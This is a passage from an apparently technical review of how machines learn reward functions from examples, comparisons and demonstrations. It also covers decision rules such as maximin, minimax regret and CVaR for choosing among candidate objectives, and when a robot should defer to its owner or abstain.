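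Comparisons of rewards suit this structure less well than examples of text do. The phone number example fixes what each part must produce, so the computer can check the parts separately. A comparison constrains only the total. Suppose a reward program has a bonus for speed and a penalty for crossing flowers, each a whole number from 1 to 10, and the owner prefers the slow route. The penalty must then be at least as large as the bonus, which holds for 55 of the 100 combinations. A join allows every combination of its parts, so describing those 55 takes a union of ten joins, one for each bonus value. Le and colleagues use this kind of splitting when the requirement on one part depends on the value of another. The result is still exact, but less can be shared as a comparison ties more parts together.

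Koppel (2021), in *Version Space Algebras are Acyclic Tree Automata*, shows that version-space algebras belong to a wider class of structures called tree automata. A tree automaton is a set of rules that accepts or rejects a program by working through its parts. Koppel gives a fast way to translate any version-space algebra into a tree automaton, so results and tools for tree automata also apply to version spaces.

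A system can store the whole set without its users benefiting from it. FlashFill ranks the programs that fit the user's examples and runs the top one. Le and colleagues quote John Walkenbach, an Excel textbook writer, who called it a great concept but warned that "it can also lead to lots of bad data" because users check a few cells and assume the rest are right. FlashFill could have run the other programs it had available and found the cells where their outputs differed.

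### Reward machines and solvers

Some objectives depend on what has already happened. A reward machine expresses such an objective as a small automaton whose nodes are stages of the task. Events move it from node to node, and each move gives a reward. A robot that patrols rooms A, B, C and D in order needs four nodes, one for each room it may have to visit next. With four events, the machine has 16 arrows, one for each pair of node and event. Each arrow could lead to any of the four nodes, so there are 4¹⁶ possible structures, or about 4.3 billion, not counting the choice of rewards.

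A SAT solver can search a class like this without listing it. Given a set of conditions on true-or-false variables, it either finds values that satisfy them all or proves that no such values exist. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) uses one variable for each possible arrow, or 64 for the patrol. The feedback is the behaviour of an expert whose current stage nobody can see. If the expert acts differently in the same place after two different histories, those histories must lead to different nodes. Each such pair of histories becomes a condition for the solver.

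The patrol task produced 7,264 pairs, and the solver took 0.81 seconds. To find every structure that fits, Shehab and colleagues repeatedly added a condition that excluded the solution they had just found, until none were left. They found six solutions, all of which were the true structure with three of its nodes renamed. A separate step then finds rewards that explain the expert's behaviour. Their guarantee covers the patrol task if the histories are up to 256 steps long, but six steps were enough in practice.

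They also assumed that it doesn't matter how long the robot stays in a room. Without this assumption, there were 168,341 pairs and the solver took 6.97 seconds. The assumption made the whole procedure faster by orders of magnitude, mostly by reducing the time spent writing the conditions for the solver.

The result was less conclusive for a task with toy blocks, in which a robot had to build stack a and then stack b without ever building a forbidden stack d. The reward was 1 at every step from success onward, while building d gave 0.2 once and nothing afterwards. After either ending, all actions are equally good, so the expert acts at random and its behaviour doesn't show which ending is the good one. More than 1,000 structures with up to four nodes fitted the expert's behaviour. When Shehab and colleagues allowed only three nodes, a single structure remained, apart from renaming, but three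 nodes are too few to represent the four stages of the true task.

This method still needs someone to say which places count as which event. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) removes that requirement by having the solver find the events and the arrows together. For a patrol with 16 places and four events, this adds 64 variables. The learner can also request longer histories when needed.

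### REMAP: a reward machine from comparisons

Comparisons can also determine a reward machine. *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri, 2023) presents an algorithm for this called REMAP. It adapts L*, a 1987 algorithm in which a teacher states the value of each sequence of events. In REMAP, the teacher instead says which of two sequences is better, or that they are equal. The teacher also occasionally checks a complete machine and, if it is wrong, supplies a counterexample, which is a sequence the machine scores wrongly, along with its correct value.

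Their worked example uses two abstract events, which we can think of as waiting and ringing a doorbell. The first ring earns 1, and everything else earns 0. REMAP proceeds as follows:

1. It makes a table of short sequences and gives each one a variable for its unknown value. The first sequences are doing nothing, waiting once and ringing once. The teacher says that doing nothing and waiting are equal and that ringing is better.
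2. It merges variables that are equal, a step called unification. Doing nothing and waiting now share the variable x, and ringing has the variable y, with x < y. However long the table becomes, it never has more variables than there are possible rewards.
3. It extends the table until every continuation matches a row it already has. The teacher says that ringing and then waiting, and ringing twice, are both equal to doing nothing, so both have the value x. The table now describes a machine with two nodes, in which any event after a ring leads back to the start.
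4. It passes the inequalities to a solver, which finds actual values. If the possible rewards are 0 and 1, then x = 0 and y = 1.
5. It presents this machine to the teacher, who rejects it. The counterexample is ring, wait, ring, which should earn 0. The machine gives it 1, because waiting has returned the machine to the start.
6. It adds the counterexample to the table and finds the contradiction. Doing nothing and ring-then-wait have the same value, but one more ring leads to y in the first case and x in the second. They cannot be the same node, so REMAP adds a column for the extra ring.

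| Events so far | Value now | Value after one more ring |
|---|---|---|
| None | x | y |
| Ring | y | x |
| Ring, wait | x | x |
| Ring, wait, ring | x | x |

The table now has three different rows, which become three nodes, and the new machine passes the check.

Before the solver runs, the table represents a set of machines. If the possible rewards had been 0, 1 and 2, the condition x < y would have had three solutions, giving three machines with the same nodes and arrows but different rewards. Hsiung and colleagues prove that every machine in this set is consistent with all the answers, and that any other consistent machine has more nodes. REMAP therefore holds only the smallest consistent machines, not the full version space. It moves to larger machines when a counterexample shows that the small ones are wrong.

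REMAP makes at most n + k − 1 checks, where n is the number of nodes in the smallest correct machine and k is the number of possible rewards. The limit is four in the doorbell example, and the run above used two. The number of comparisons grows faster because REMAP has to sort all the sequences in its table. Hsiung and colleagues tested it on 14 tasks from two simulated worlds, one of office errands and one of gathering materials and making tools. When the teacher could check machines exactly, the number of comparisons closely followed the curve 0.2114 N ln N, where N is the number of different sequences in the final table. That is about 1,460 comparisons for 1,000 sequences and 19,500 for 10,000. L* would need exactly N statements of value, so using comparisons requires more questions in total, although each one may be easier to answer.

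Exact checks are often impossible, so the teacher can test each machine on random sequences. To be 95% sure that the final machine errs on at most 5% of such sequences, the teacher needs at least 74 sequences for the first check and 199 for the tenth. In the experiments, both the chance of learning exactly the right machine and the quality of the resulting behaviour approached their best values as the sample size increased.

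These guarantees require a teacher whose answers, including every answer of "equal", are all consistent with a single ranking, and who knows the correct value of each counterexample. REMAP's teacher must also compare sequences by the reward for the last event alone, rather than by the usual total reward. In the doorbell example, wait-then-ring and ring-then-wait both earn 1 in total, but the teacher must prefer wait-then-ring because its last event earns more. A person who judged the whole sequence would call them equal, and REMAP would then merge two values that should stay separate. Hsiung and colleagues leave inconsistent teachers and more realistic models of preference to future work, and their experiments used simulated teachers that never erred.

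### One program from a sketch

Engineers often know the outline of a reward function but not the numbers. *Programmatic Reward Design by Example* (Zhou and Li, 2021) lets the engineer write a sketch, a program with holes in place of the unknown numbers. In one task, an agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The sketch has five holes for the rewards and penalties attached to such events.

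The engineer also states conditions that the numbers must meet. For example, no event may earn more than reaching the goal. The penalty for dropping the key must also cancel the reward for picking it up, or the agent could earn unlimited reward by repeatedly picking it up and dropping it. These conditions are linear inequalities, so the permitted values form a region like the polytope above, with one dimension per hole, even before any demonstration arrives.

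Demonstrations could narrow this region further, but Zhou and Li use them to search for the most likely program. A neural network learns to distinguish the expert's trajectories from the agent's. The algorithm samples numbers for the holes and favours those for which the network classifies the agent's best trajectories as the expert's. The output is one completed program, so it can contain only one penalty for dropping the key, even though −1, −2 and −100 all meet the engineer's condition if a pick-up earns 1.

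Zhou and Li had a practical reason to settle for one reward function. A computer can test an ordinary program against an example input and output by running it. But a demonstration shows only how an expert behaves under an unknown reward function, so to test a candidate exactly, the computer must work out the best behaviour under that candidate, which takes a lot of computing. Zhou and Li report that their programs outperformed existing methods of reward learning and worked with only a few demonstrations. That may be enough for someone who wants a trained agent, but it doesn't show which other numbers in the reward function would have explained the demonstrations equally well. Those differences can matter. Zhou and Li point out that if the penalty for needlessly closing the door is too high, a half-trained agent may learn to stay away from the door altogether.

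### How the cost grows

A solver's running time depends on the amount of feedback as well as on the size of the class. In *Optimal Program Synthesis via Abstract Interpretation*, Mell, Zdancewic and Bastani (2024) searched for short programs that recognise behaviour in videos, such as one mouse sniffing another. They compared their own method with one based on an SMT solver, which is like a SAT solver but also handles conditions on numbers. Both methods had to find the best-scoring program and prove that no other scored higher. On two tasks, the solver was competitive when given three or four trajectories but slowed down sharply as they added more, and practical datasets have hundreds or thousands.

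Their own method is faster because it judges many programs at once. Suppose a program reports sniffing whenever two mice are within a distance θ of each other, where θ is between 0 and 100. In one video frame the mice are 101 apart and not sniffing, and in another they are 65 apart and sniffing. Every θ from 0 to 50 gets exactly one frame right, and every θ from 75 to 100 gets both right. Two evaluations, one for each range, therefore score two infinite sets of programs. The search can then stop, because no program can beat a perfect score. It never examines values of θ from 65 to 75, which are also perfect. A machine that had to keep the whole version space would need to continue splitting the range, which takes more computation than finding one of the best programs.

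Even finding the best program often took too long. With 100 trajectories per task, Mell and colleagues proved that their answer was optimal within ten minutes on only three of the 17 tasks in one benchmark, even though the programs had at most three conditions and two unknown numbers.

In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, Roy and Huang (2026) measured the resources needed to keep every candidate objective. Their objectives are formulas about the order of events, such as a rule that every pickup must be followed by a delivery before the next pickup. The teacher labels sequences of events as acceptable or not. One version of their learner generates all formulas up to a given size, counted in events and operators, and deletes those that contradict a label. Another version does not list the formulas but gives a SAT solver the conditions they must meet.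 The figures below are for formulas over three events.

| Size limit | Stored list | SAT solver |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.8 s, 350 MB | 3.0 s, 415 MB |
| 8 | 8.8 s, 702 MB | 22.4 s, 486 MB |
| 9 | 70 s, 3,471 MB | 2 of 8 runs finished in 600 s, 579 MB |
| 10 | no figure | 0 of 8 runs finished in 600 s, 709 MB |

The list did surprisingly well. It stored as many as 5.1 million formulas at a size limit of 8, and a single run at a limit of 9 generated 31.4 million. But each step up in size multiplied the number of formulas by roughly seven to ten, so a faster computer would allow only another step or two. The solver used much less memory at the larger sizes and ran out of time instead.

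The solver ran out of time because it was still ruling out rival formulas. In all 16 of its runs at limits of 9 and 10, its current formula was already equivalent to the right one, and many of the rivals were the same formulas in a different encoding. Finding an objective that fits can be quick, but proving that no different objective also fits takes far longer. A method that is meant to keep the whole set of fitting objectives can't skip that proof, as a method that returns a point estimate can.

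The teacher, by contrast, had little to do. When the learner stored a list of formulas, it needed an average of only 6.2 more labels after the first ten, because it chose sequences on which the remaining formulas disagreed. Computing time and memory therefore limit these methods more than human effort does, at least with Roy and Huang's simulated teacher, which never made a mistake.

### Reward programs written by language models

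Language models can avoid the search by writing plausible reward programs directly. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of methods that use language as feedback, describes several such systems. In Eureka, which Ma and colleagues introduced in 2024, a language model writes reward code and revises it using summaries of how training went. A later system, CARD, revises the code using feedback on trajectories, which avoids training a new agent for every revision. PROF extends the approach to settings where the agent learns only from recorded data.

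These systems work towards a better program rather than trying to keep every program that fits. Still, it would be easy to build a version space from their output. A language model could propose 1,000 programs, and a computer could run each one on both trajectories in every comparison and delete any program that scores the rejected trajectory higher. Fifty comparisons would take 100,000 runs of a short function and no training. The programs could use any features and any memory of past events that the language model included.

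This would lose completeness. Roy and Huang's list contains every formula up to its size limit, apart from some redundant forms, so when only one meaning survives, no other formula within that limit can fit the labels. Filtering a batch of proposals shows only that the rejected proposals don't fit. Their experiments with hints suggest how much this could matter. A hint, such as "something required is missing", restricted the search to certain kinds of formula, and the search widened only if none of those agreed with the labels. Correct hints reduced the number of labels needed. With incorrect hints, the learner found the right formula in 74 of 100 runs instead of all 100, and in simulated environments in 43 of 80 instead of all 80. In the failed runs, some wrong formula fitted every label, so the search never widened. A language model could restrict the set in the same way by leaving out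 relevant programs. If none of its programs mentions flower beds, the survivors may all recommend Fast, however much the owner cares about the flower beds.

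## How should a machine choose when the remaining objectives disagree?

The delivery robot still has three candidate objectives. Fast is the best action under r1 and r2, but Slow is best under r3. If one action were best under all three, the robot could take it without knowing which objective was right. Since none is, the robot needs a rule for weighing what an action gains under some objectives against what it loses under others. The common rules give different answers even in this small example, and each of the three actions is chosen under at least one of them.

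### Four decision rules

The most familiar rule is expected value, which multiplies an action's value under each candidate by that candidate's probability and sums the results. A version space has no probabilities, so the simplest option is to weight the candidates equally. Fast then averages (10 + 6 − 6)/3 = 10/3, Slow averages 7/3 and Wait averages 0. The robot chooses Fast because the gains under r1 and r2 outweigh the damage under r3.

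Under maximin, the robot chooses the action whose worst value is highest. The worst values are −6 for Fast, −1 for Slow and 0 for Wait, so it waits.

Minimax regret compares each action with the best one available under the same candidate:

| Regret | Fast | Slow | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under r1, where the best value is 10 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Under r2, where the best value is 6 | 0 | 7 | 6 |
| Under r3, where the best value is 4 | 10 | 0 | 4 |
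| Largest | 10 | 7 | 10 |

Slow has the smallest maximum regret, so the robot chooses it. Regan and Boutilier, in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, trace this rule to Leonard Savage, who suggested it without endorsing it. They prefer it to maximin because it penalizes an action for a low value only if another action would have done better under the same candidate. It also guarantees that, whichever candidate is right, no action would have beaten Slow by more than 7.

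The fourth rule, conditional value at risk (CVaR), comes from finance. It averages an action's value over the worst share of cases, called the tail. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, apply it to uncertain rewards, using a definition that also works for a finite list of candidates:

CVaR(X) = max over σ of { σ − E[max(0, σ − X)] / (1 − α) }

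Here X is the action's value, which varies with the candidate, E is the average over candidates, and 1 − α is the share of probability in the tail. If the three candidates are equally likely and the tail is two-thirds, CVaR is the average of the two worst values. This is 1.5 for Slow and 0 for both Fast and Wait, so the robot chooses Slow. It chooses Wait if the tail is smaller than 5/12, and Fast if the tail is larger than 5/6. CVaR is the same as maximin when the tail contains only the worst candidate, and as expected value when the tail contains all of them.

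Brown and colleagues maximise λ × expected value + (1 − λ) × CVaR, where CVaR is the average over the worst cases and the user sets λ between 0 and 1. In one test, a factory could replace machine parts at a roughly known cost or let the machines age, which was cheap on average but occasionally ruinous. They sampled 2,000 possible reward functions and calculated CVaR over the worst 1%. With λ = 1, the best policy never replaced any parts. With λ = 0, it always replaced them in the oldest machines and sometimes in younger ones. Between these extremes, giving up a little average performance made the bad cases much less bad. Brown and colleagues criticise pure maximin as too cautious, like a car that never merges onto a busy highway.

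Their method solves problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends it to continuous movements and to environments whose workings are unknown. But both versions need a probability for each candidate.

### Choosing at random

A robot can also choose by lottery. Fast and Slow do badly under different candidates, so randomising between them gives some protection against each candidate. If the robot chooses Fast with probability 5/17 and Slow with probability 12/17, its expected value is 18/17 under r2 and r3, and higher under r1. Waiting guarantees only 0, so a maximin robot that can randomise no longer waits. For minimax regret, the best lottery chooses Fast with probability 7/17 and Slow with probability 10/17, which lowers the largest regret from 7 to 70/17, or about 4.1.

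*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives an even simpler case. One of two actions earns 1 per step and the other earns nothing, but the machine doesn't know which is which. Neither action alone guarantees anything, while tossing a coin at every step guarantees half the possible total on average, or 5 out of 10 with a discount factor of 0.9. If the machine could see its reward after the first step, it could choose the rewarded action from then on and expect 9.5. This advantage disappears if every mixture of the two reward functions is also a candidate, because both actions always earn ½ under an even mixture and the machine learns nothing from seeing its rewards.

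These guarantees apply only to averages. If r3 is the true objective, the robot has a 29% chance of driving through the flower bed, for a value of −6, and otherwise takes the slow route, for a value of 4, so the owner never receives the average of 18/17. Grand-Clément adds that lotteries can be hard to explain to the people who must carry them out, for instance when a policy recommends medical treatments.

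### How the numbers can mislead each rule

Constants and positive scaling don't change which actions a candidate prefers, but they can change the choice of a rule that compares values across candidates. Maximin is sensitive to constants:

| Added to every value of r3 | Worst value of Fast | Worst value of Slow | Worst value of Wait | Maximin chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | −26 | −16 | −20 | Slow |
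| 0 | −6 | −1 | 0 | Wait |
| +20 | 6 | −1 | 0 | Fast |

When r3's values are high, they are never the lowest, so maximin ignores r3, the only candidate that takes the flower bed into account. When they are low, r3 alone determines the choice. Puppe and Schlag (2006) describe this focus on the case with the lowest payoffs, however low they are, as a central objection to maximin. They show that a standard set of axioms supports maximin only if the payoffs possible in different cases overlap.

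CVaR has the same weakness, and it affected one of Brown and colleagues' experiments. A demonstrator crossed a grid on white cells and avoided red ones, which didn't reveal how bad red was. Some of the sampled reward functions penalized every cell heavily, and red only slightly more than white. These dominated the tail, so the most cautious policy shortened its path by crossing a red cell. Brown and colleagues also scored each policy by how much it beat the demonstrator under each reward function. This cancels any constant that affects both equally, and the most cautious policy then avoided red altogether.

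However, the choice of baseline alone can determine what the robot does. Suppose a maximin robot measures every action against Slow. Slow scores 0 under every candidate objective, while Fast scores −10 under r3 and Wait scores −4 under r1, so the robot chooses Slow. It would likewise choose Fast if it measured against Fast, and Wait if it measured against Wait. An action can replace the baseline only by beating it under every candidate, and here none does.

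Minimax regret compares each option with the best value under the same candidate objective, so adding a constant to an objective has no effect, but rescaling it can change the choice. If we divide every value of r3 by ten, the regret of going Fast under r3 falls from 10 to 1. Fast then has the smallest maximum regret and the robot drives through the flower bed, although r3 still ranks the options in the same order. Expected value has the same problem, because doubling r3 changes the choice from Fast to Slow.

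Regret also depends on which actions are available. Suppose the robot can also Sprint, which is worth 12 under r1 and r2 but −10 under r3 because it wrecks more flowers. The largest regrets become 14 for Sprint, 10 for Fast, 13 for Slow and 12 for Wait. Fast now has the smallest of these, so adding Sprint makes the robot switch from Slow to Fast, even though it doesn't choose Sprint.

Another weakness of expected value with equal weights is that it counts duplicate objectives twice. If the list contains r3 twice, the averages are 1 for Fast and 2.75 for Slow, so the robot chooses Slow. Duplicates are common when objectives are programs, since the same objective can be written in many ways. They don't affect maximin or minimax regret.

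No rule for choosing between options has every property that designers might reasonably want. *Games Against Nature* (Milnor, 1951) lists properties that a good rule might have and studies which rules have them. *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice* (Maskin, 1979) sets out Milnor's results and extends them. These results concern unknown states of the world, but candidate objectives can take the place of states. Suppose a rule ranks options the same way whatever else is available, and ranks one option above another if it is better under every candidate. Suppose also that the ranking stays the same when the candidates are relabelled or a constant is added to any one of them. Milnor proved that the only such rule is the equal-weight average. But duplicating a candidate can change the average's ranking, and it is reasonable to require that duplicates make no difference.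 Designers therefore have to decide which of the five requirements they can give up with the least harm.

### Putting candidates on a common scale

One way to make candidates comparable is to rescale each so that its worst option is worth 0 and its best is worth 1. Regret is then 1 minus value, so maximin and minimax regret become the same rule. This rule can't choose between the robot's three actions, because each has a worst value of 0: Wait under r1, Slow under r2 and Fast under r3. A lottery breaks the tie, since tossing a coin between Fast and Slow guarantees an expected value of at least 0.5 under every candidate. Rescaling also treats the gap between best and worst as equally serious under every candidate, even if the worst is a ruined flower bed under one and a lukewarm meal under another.

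Another way is to choose an outcome that can serve as the unit under every candidate. Suppose waiting is worth 0 and each pound refunded to the owner adds 1. Under r3, the owner would need £6 to be as happy with a fast trip as with no trip. Under r3 divided by ten, 60 pence would be enough. The two are now different objectives, and the owner can tell the robot which is right by saying whether a £3 refund would make up for a fast trip. The polytope example did this by fixing the weight on crossing a flower bed at −1, which made one crossing the unit.

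Money isn't always a suitable unit. Regan and Boutilier point to the standard gamble from decision analysis, in which a person chooses between a certain outcome and a lottery over two reference outcomes, one good and one bad. If the person is indifferent when the chance of the good outcome is 70%, the certain outcome lies 70% of the way from bad to good. Someone still has to choose the reference outcomes, and a different pair could lead a robust rule to a different action. But the choice is at least explicit, so people can discuss whether it is sensible.

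### Regret over many steps

So far the robot has made one choice, so we could list its options. Over many steps, the number of policies grows too quickly for us to list them. With two actions in each of 20 states, there are over a million policies, even without counting lotteries.

In 2009, Regan and Boutilier described each policy by its visitation frequencies instead. The frequency f(s, a) adds up the probability of being in state s and taking action a at each step, with later steps discounted. The policy's expected return is then a weighted sum:

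return = r·f = Σ r(s, a) f(s, a)

For example, take the robot from the gate and door example, starting at the gate with γ = 0.5. If it goes straight to the door and stays, its frequency is 1 for the move and ½ + ¼ + … = 1 for staying at the door. If it never leaves, its frequency is 2 for staying at the gate. The frequencies of any policy satisfy a balance condition in each state:

total frequency of s = chance of starting in s + γ × frequency of arriving in s

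Any non-negative frequencies that meet this condition also describe a policy. Dividing f(s, a) by the total frequency of s gives the policy's probability of taking a in s. We can therefore search over lists of numbers that satisfy linear equations instead of searching over policies directly.

Let ℛ be the polytope of reward functions that fit the feedback so far. Regan and Boutilier define regret in three stages:

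- regret of f under r: Reg(f, r) = max over policies g of (r·g − r·f)
- largest regret of f: MR(f) = max over r in ℛ of Reg(f, r)
- minimax regret: MMR = min over f of MR(f)

Comparing every policy f with the best policy g at each corner of the polytope would identify the policy whose largest regret is smallest. But a polytope may have too many corners to list, so the method alternates between two calculations to find the relevant ones.

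The master problem is a linear program that uses a short list of pairs, each consisting of a reward function r and its best policy g. It finds the f that minimises δ, subject to r·g − r·f ≤ δ for every pair on the list and to the balance conditions. The subproblem takes this f and searches the whole polytope for the reward function under which f has the largest regret. If that regret is greater than δ, the new pair is added to the list and the master problem runs again. If it equals δ, the method has found the best policy.

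Suppose that staying at the gate earns between 0 and 1 per step, staying at the door earns between 0 and 3, and moving earns nothing. We can start with the policy of never leaving the gate:

| Round | Policy | δ from the master problem | Most damaging rewards (gate, door) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Never leave the gate | No pairs yet | (0, 3) | 3 |
| 2 | Go to the door and stay | 0 | (1, 0) | 2 |
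| 3 | At the gate, set off with probability 3/7 each step | 1.2 | Either of these | 1.2 |

In the third round the two numbers match, so the method stops. It needed only two of the polytope's four corners.

### Why regret does not split by step

Most planning methods work backwards one step at a time, which makes long problems manageable. *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2020) shows that, for a single known reward function, a policy's regret is the sum of what it gives up at each step compared with the best action there. Searching for the worst candidate makes this difficult, because the same candidate must apply at every step.

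Suppose the delivery robot makes two trips for the same owner, and we ignore discounting. If it goes Fast once and Slow once, its total regret is 6 under r1, 7 under r2 and 10 under r3, so its largest regret is 10. A method that picks the worst candidate separately for each trip would assign a regret of 10 to the fast trip, using r3, and 7 to the slow trip, using r2. But the owner has only one of these objectives, so the total regret cannot be 17. Going Slow twice has a largest regret of 14 by either calculation. The step-by-step method would therefore choose two slow trips, although one of each has a lower largest regret.

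Rigter and colleagues offer a compromise in which the worst candidate may change only every n steps. A larger n gives a more accurate answer but takes more computation. They also claim that their method is exact and efficient if the uncertainty at each step is independent of the rest. *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) casts doubt on this as a general claim, because it proves that minimising regret is NP-hard even with independent uncertainty about where each action leads. A method that is fast and exact in every such case is therefore unlikely to exist. Uncertainty about a person's objective is also rarely independent, since someone who cares about one flower bed probably cares about the next one too.

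### Where the cost lies

In Regan and Boutilier's method, the master problem is about as easy as ordinary planning with a known reward function. Almost all the computation goes into the subproblem, which must choose a reward function r and a rival policy g together. Their product r·g makes the problem non-linear. The best possible return is a convex function of r, and a search for the highest point of a convex function over a polytope can get stuck at a corner that is higher than its neighbours but not the highest overall.

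They avoid the product by describing the rival policy through its values. Let V(s) be its value from state s, and Q(s, a) the value of taking action a in s and then following it. A variable I(s, a) is 1 if the rival takes a in s and 0 if it doesn't. The program requires

V(s) ≥ Q(s, a) and V(s) ≤ Q(s, a) + M(1 − I(s, a))

where M is a large number. For the chosen action, the two conditions force V and Q to be equal. For every other action, M makes the second condition too weak to matter. All the conditions are now linear, but the program has a yes-or-no variable for every pair of state and action. That makes it a mixed-integer program, and solving one can take time that grows very quickly with its size. A problem with 90 states and 10 actions has 900 such variables.

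Regan and Boutilier found the exact method practical only for small problems. A faster version lets the yes-or-no variables take fractional values. On small random problems, its estimates of minimax regret were wrong by well under 10% on average, and it took under three seconds on the problem with 900 variables. But it may miss the most damaging reward function, so its estimate can be too low and no longer guarantees a limit on regret. That may be acceptable when the machine uses the estimate to choose its next question, as Regan and Boutilier do.

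Maximin is much easier to compute than minimax regret. For a fixed policy, the return is a linear function of r, so finding the worst reward function is a linear program. Grand-Clément shows that for a finite list of candidates r₁, r₂, …, the whole problem is to maximise t subject to t ≤ rᵢ·f for every i and the balance conditions. Minimax regret is also easy when the list is short, because we can find each candidate's best possible return Vᵢ by standard planning, then minimise δ subject to Vᵢ − rᵢ·f ≤ δ. Regret is therefore hard mainly when the candidates are stored as inequalities, which can describe a set with far more corners than anyone could list.

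### Nondominated policies

The rival policy in the subproblem must be the best for some reward function in the polytope. *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* (Regan and Boutilier, 2010) calls such a policy nondominated. In the delivery example, Fast and Slow are nondominated, but Wait isn't, because it is never the best action under r1, r2 or r3. The robot can therefore calculate regret without comparing any action with Wait, even though Wait was the maximin choice among single actions.

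If the machine has a list of all nondominated policies, it can replace the mixed-integer program with one small linear program for each policy g on the list. Each program finds the reward function in the polytope that gives g the greatest advantage over f. On random problems with three to seven states, this took about a tenth as long.

To build the list, the machine starts with the best policy for an arbitrary reward function. It then tries changing a policy's action in a single state, using a linear program to search for a reward function under which the change would beat every policy on the list. If it finds one, it computes the best policy for that reward function and adds it to the list. The list is complete when no such change remains for any policy on it.

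The length of the list depends mostly on how many numbers define the reward function. When the reward depended on two yes-or-no features of the state, which takes four numbers, increasing the states from 4 to 64 raised the average only from about 3 policies to 11. With 64 states throughout, increasing the numbers had a far larger effect:

| Numbers that define the reward | Average nondominated policies | Average time to find them |
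|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 second |
| 4 | 10 | 5 seconds |
| 6 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

A partial list of policies may be good enough. *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs* (Regan and Boutilier, 2011) gives an algorithm that adds policies where the current list falls furthest short of the best possible return. If the shortfall is at most ε for every reward function in the polytope, the computed minimax regret is too low by at most ε, and the chosen policy's largest regret is at most 2ε above the true minimum. After 500 policies, the shortfall was well under 1% of its starting value. The list can also improve as the person's answers cut the polytope. Some policies may no longer be best under any remaining reward function, and the machine can replace them with more useful ones.

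### Several policies instead of one

Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, study a finite list of candidates that may differ in how the environment works as well as in their rewards, and they also rule out lotteries. They prove that finding the best single policy is then NP-hard by reducing SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false settings that satisfy a list of conditions, to a planning problem. At each state the policy sets one variable to true or false, and each candidate gives a reward of 1 if the settings satisfy one particular condition. A policy has zero regret under every candidate only if its settings satisfy all the conditions at once.

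Maximin can also be hard to compute when both the rewards and the environment are uncertain. Grand-Clément gives a proof, found by ChatGPT, that if rewards depend on the state an action leads to, even finding the worst case of one fixed policy can be NP-hard.

Exact answers are still possible for moderately large problems. Lutz and colleagues use a search that discards a group of policies once it can show that none of them will beat the best found so far. On 13 test problems with a five-minute limit, the search proved its policy optimal in nine, compared with three for an older exact method. The gain over simpler methods could be large. In a taxi problem with 501 states and six candidate objectives, planning for the average objective led to a maximum regret of 35.4, compared with 12.5 for the best policy.

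They focus mainly on cases where people have to approve the machine's policies in advance, but the machine will learn which candidate is right just before it acts. They therefore look for a small set of policies that covers all the candidates. The delivery robot would need only two, since Fast is best under r1 and r2 and Slow is best under r3. To choose between them, it would only have to find out whether r3 is true. In all their benchmarks, adding a second policy produced the largest fall in regret, and in two of them it removed regret entirely.

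## When should it hold back or hand the decision to a person?

Expected value, maximin and minimax regret all make the robot decide on its own, even when its owner could answer a question. Under the unanimity rule, the robot departs from a default action only if another action scores higher under every remaining candidate objective. Otherwise it takes the default action or asks.

The delivery robot's default is Wait. Candidate r3 scores Fast below Wait and r2 scores Slow below Wait, so neither trip passes and the robot waits. If the owner then says that a slow trip is better than none, this rules out r2. Slow passes under both remaining candidates, r1 and r3, so the robot can make the slow trip without finding out whether the owner minds about the flower bed.

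If an action scores higher than the default under every candidate objective, and the true objective is one of the candidates, then the action also scores higher under the true objective. A robot that departs from the default only for such actions therefore never does worse than the default. A looser rule can't guarantee this, because it would allow actions that score lower under some candidate, and that candidate might be the true objective.

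The unanimity rule compares two actions under one candidate at a time, so its result doesn't change if a candidate is duplicated, shifted by a constant or multiplied by a positive number. This doesn't contradict Milnor's result, which concerns rules that rank every pair of options, because unanimity leaves Fast and Slow unranked. When the candidate reward functions form a polytope, checking an action against the default requires solving a single linear program.

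### The price of never being wrong

A rule this strict may rarely allow anything. The effect is easiest to measure in a simpler task, where a program sorts items into two classes and may refuse to label some. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, study a program that labels an item only when every hypothesis in the version space gives it the same label. This program never makes a mistake if the true hypothesis is in the hypothesis class. Its coverage, the share of items it labels, is also the highest possible for a program that is certain never to err, because any label for an item on which hypotheses in the version space disagree could be wrong. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) adds that a program might refuse less often if it had to avoid errors only with high probability, not with certainty.

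For n hypotheses and m random examples, El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

coverage ≥ 1 − (n ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m

With 100 hypotheses, 1,000 examples and δ = 5%, the program refuses at most 7.2% of items. If it instead picked any one consistent hypothesis and labelled everything, the standard bound would limit its errors to 0.8%. The bound on refusals rises much faster for larger classes, because it depends on the number of hypotheses, n, while the bound on errors depends only on ln n. With 10,000 hypotheses and the same 1,000 examples, the limit on errors is only 1.2%, but the bound on refusals doesn't guarantee that the program will label anything until it has seen more than 6,900 examples.

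Some classes are this demanding. Suppose the owner minds the robot crossing exactly one of 100 flower beds. Each bed the owner lets it cross rules out only that bed, and any untried bed might be the one that matters, so the robot has to learn about the beds almost one by one. El-Yaniv and Wiener use a class like this to show that their bound is nearly the best possible. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) describes the star number, which roughly counts how many separate exceptions of this kind a class allows. The star number determines the best refusal rate that a program can guarantee for any source of items.

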